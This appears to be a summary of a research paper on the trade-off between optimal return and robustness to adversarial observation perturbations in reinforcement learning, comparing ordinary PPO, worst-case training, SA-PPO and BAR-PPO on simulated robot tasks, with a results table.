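Robustness can require giving up reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem with three states and two actions. The best policy earns a total discounted reward of 100, but it earns nothing if an attacker can disguise any state as any other. A policy that chooses either action with equal probability in every state earns 50 with or without the attack, because its choice doesn't depend on the observation.

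This conflict arises only when perturbations can hide which action is right. If the best action in the true state is also the best action for every observation an attacker can produce, one policy can be both optimal and robust. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, from December 2025, starts from this result and examines why robust training still lowers performance so much in practice.

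The paper compares ordinary PPO with three kinds of robust training on simulated robots. Worst-case training optimises the return under the strongest attacker found during training. SA-PPO applies the idea behind SA-DQN to PPO. BAR-PPO, the paper's own method, combines ordinary training with training against an attacker that changes the action probabilities as much as possible. Each table cell gives the return without perturbations, under uniform noise, and under the most harmful of six attacks.

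| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 2,923 / 79 | 2,101 / 2,058 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 2,835 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 3,692 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 4,628 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,815 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 4,907 / 997 | 4,732 / 4,718 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / 4,463 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,363 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 4,983 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 4,741 / 3,181 |
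| Ant | 5,381 / 5,329 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 2,026 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 5,217 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 4,979 / 2,825 |

Noise reduced the return of ordinary PPO by at most 12 percent, while the strongest attack reduced it by at least 93 percent, so tolerance to noise did not indicate resistance to attack. Protection against attacks carried over fairly well to noise. BAR-PPO lost at most 2 percent of its return under noise, although SA-PPO lost 19 percent in Hopper.

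Worst-case training reduced the clean return by 32 to 72 percent. The paper argues that a very strong attacker makes learning harder by sharply lowering the value of fragile policies, so a policy that can improve only by first becoming fragile stops improving. In a problem with two states, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution of this kind.

Training against a weaker attacker largely avoids this loss of clean return. BAR-PPO's clean return ranged from 7 percent below that of ordinary PPO to 20 percent above it, and SA-PPO did similarly well. But the strongest attack still removed 34 to 64 percent of BAR-PPO's return.
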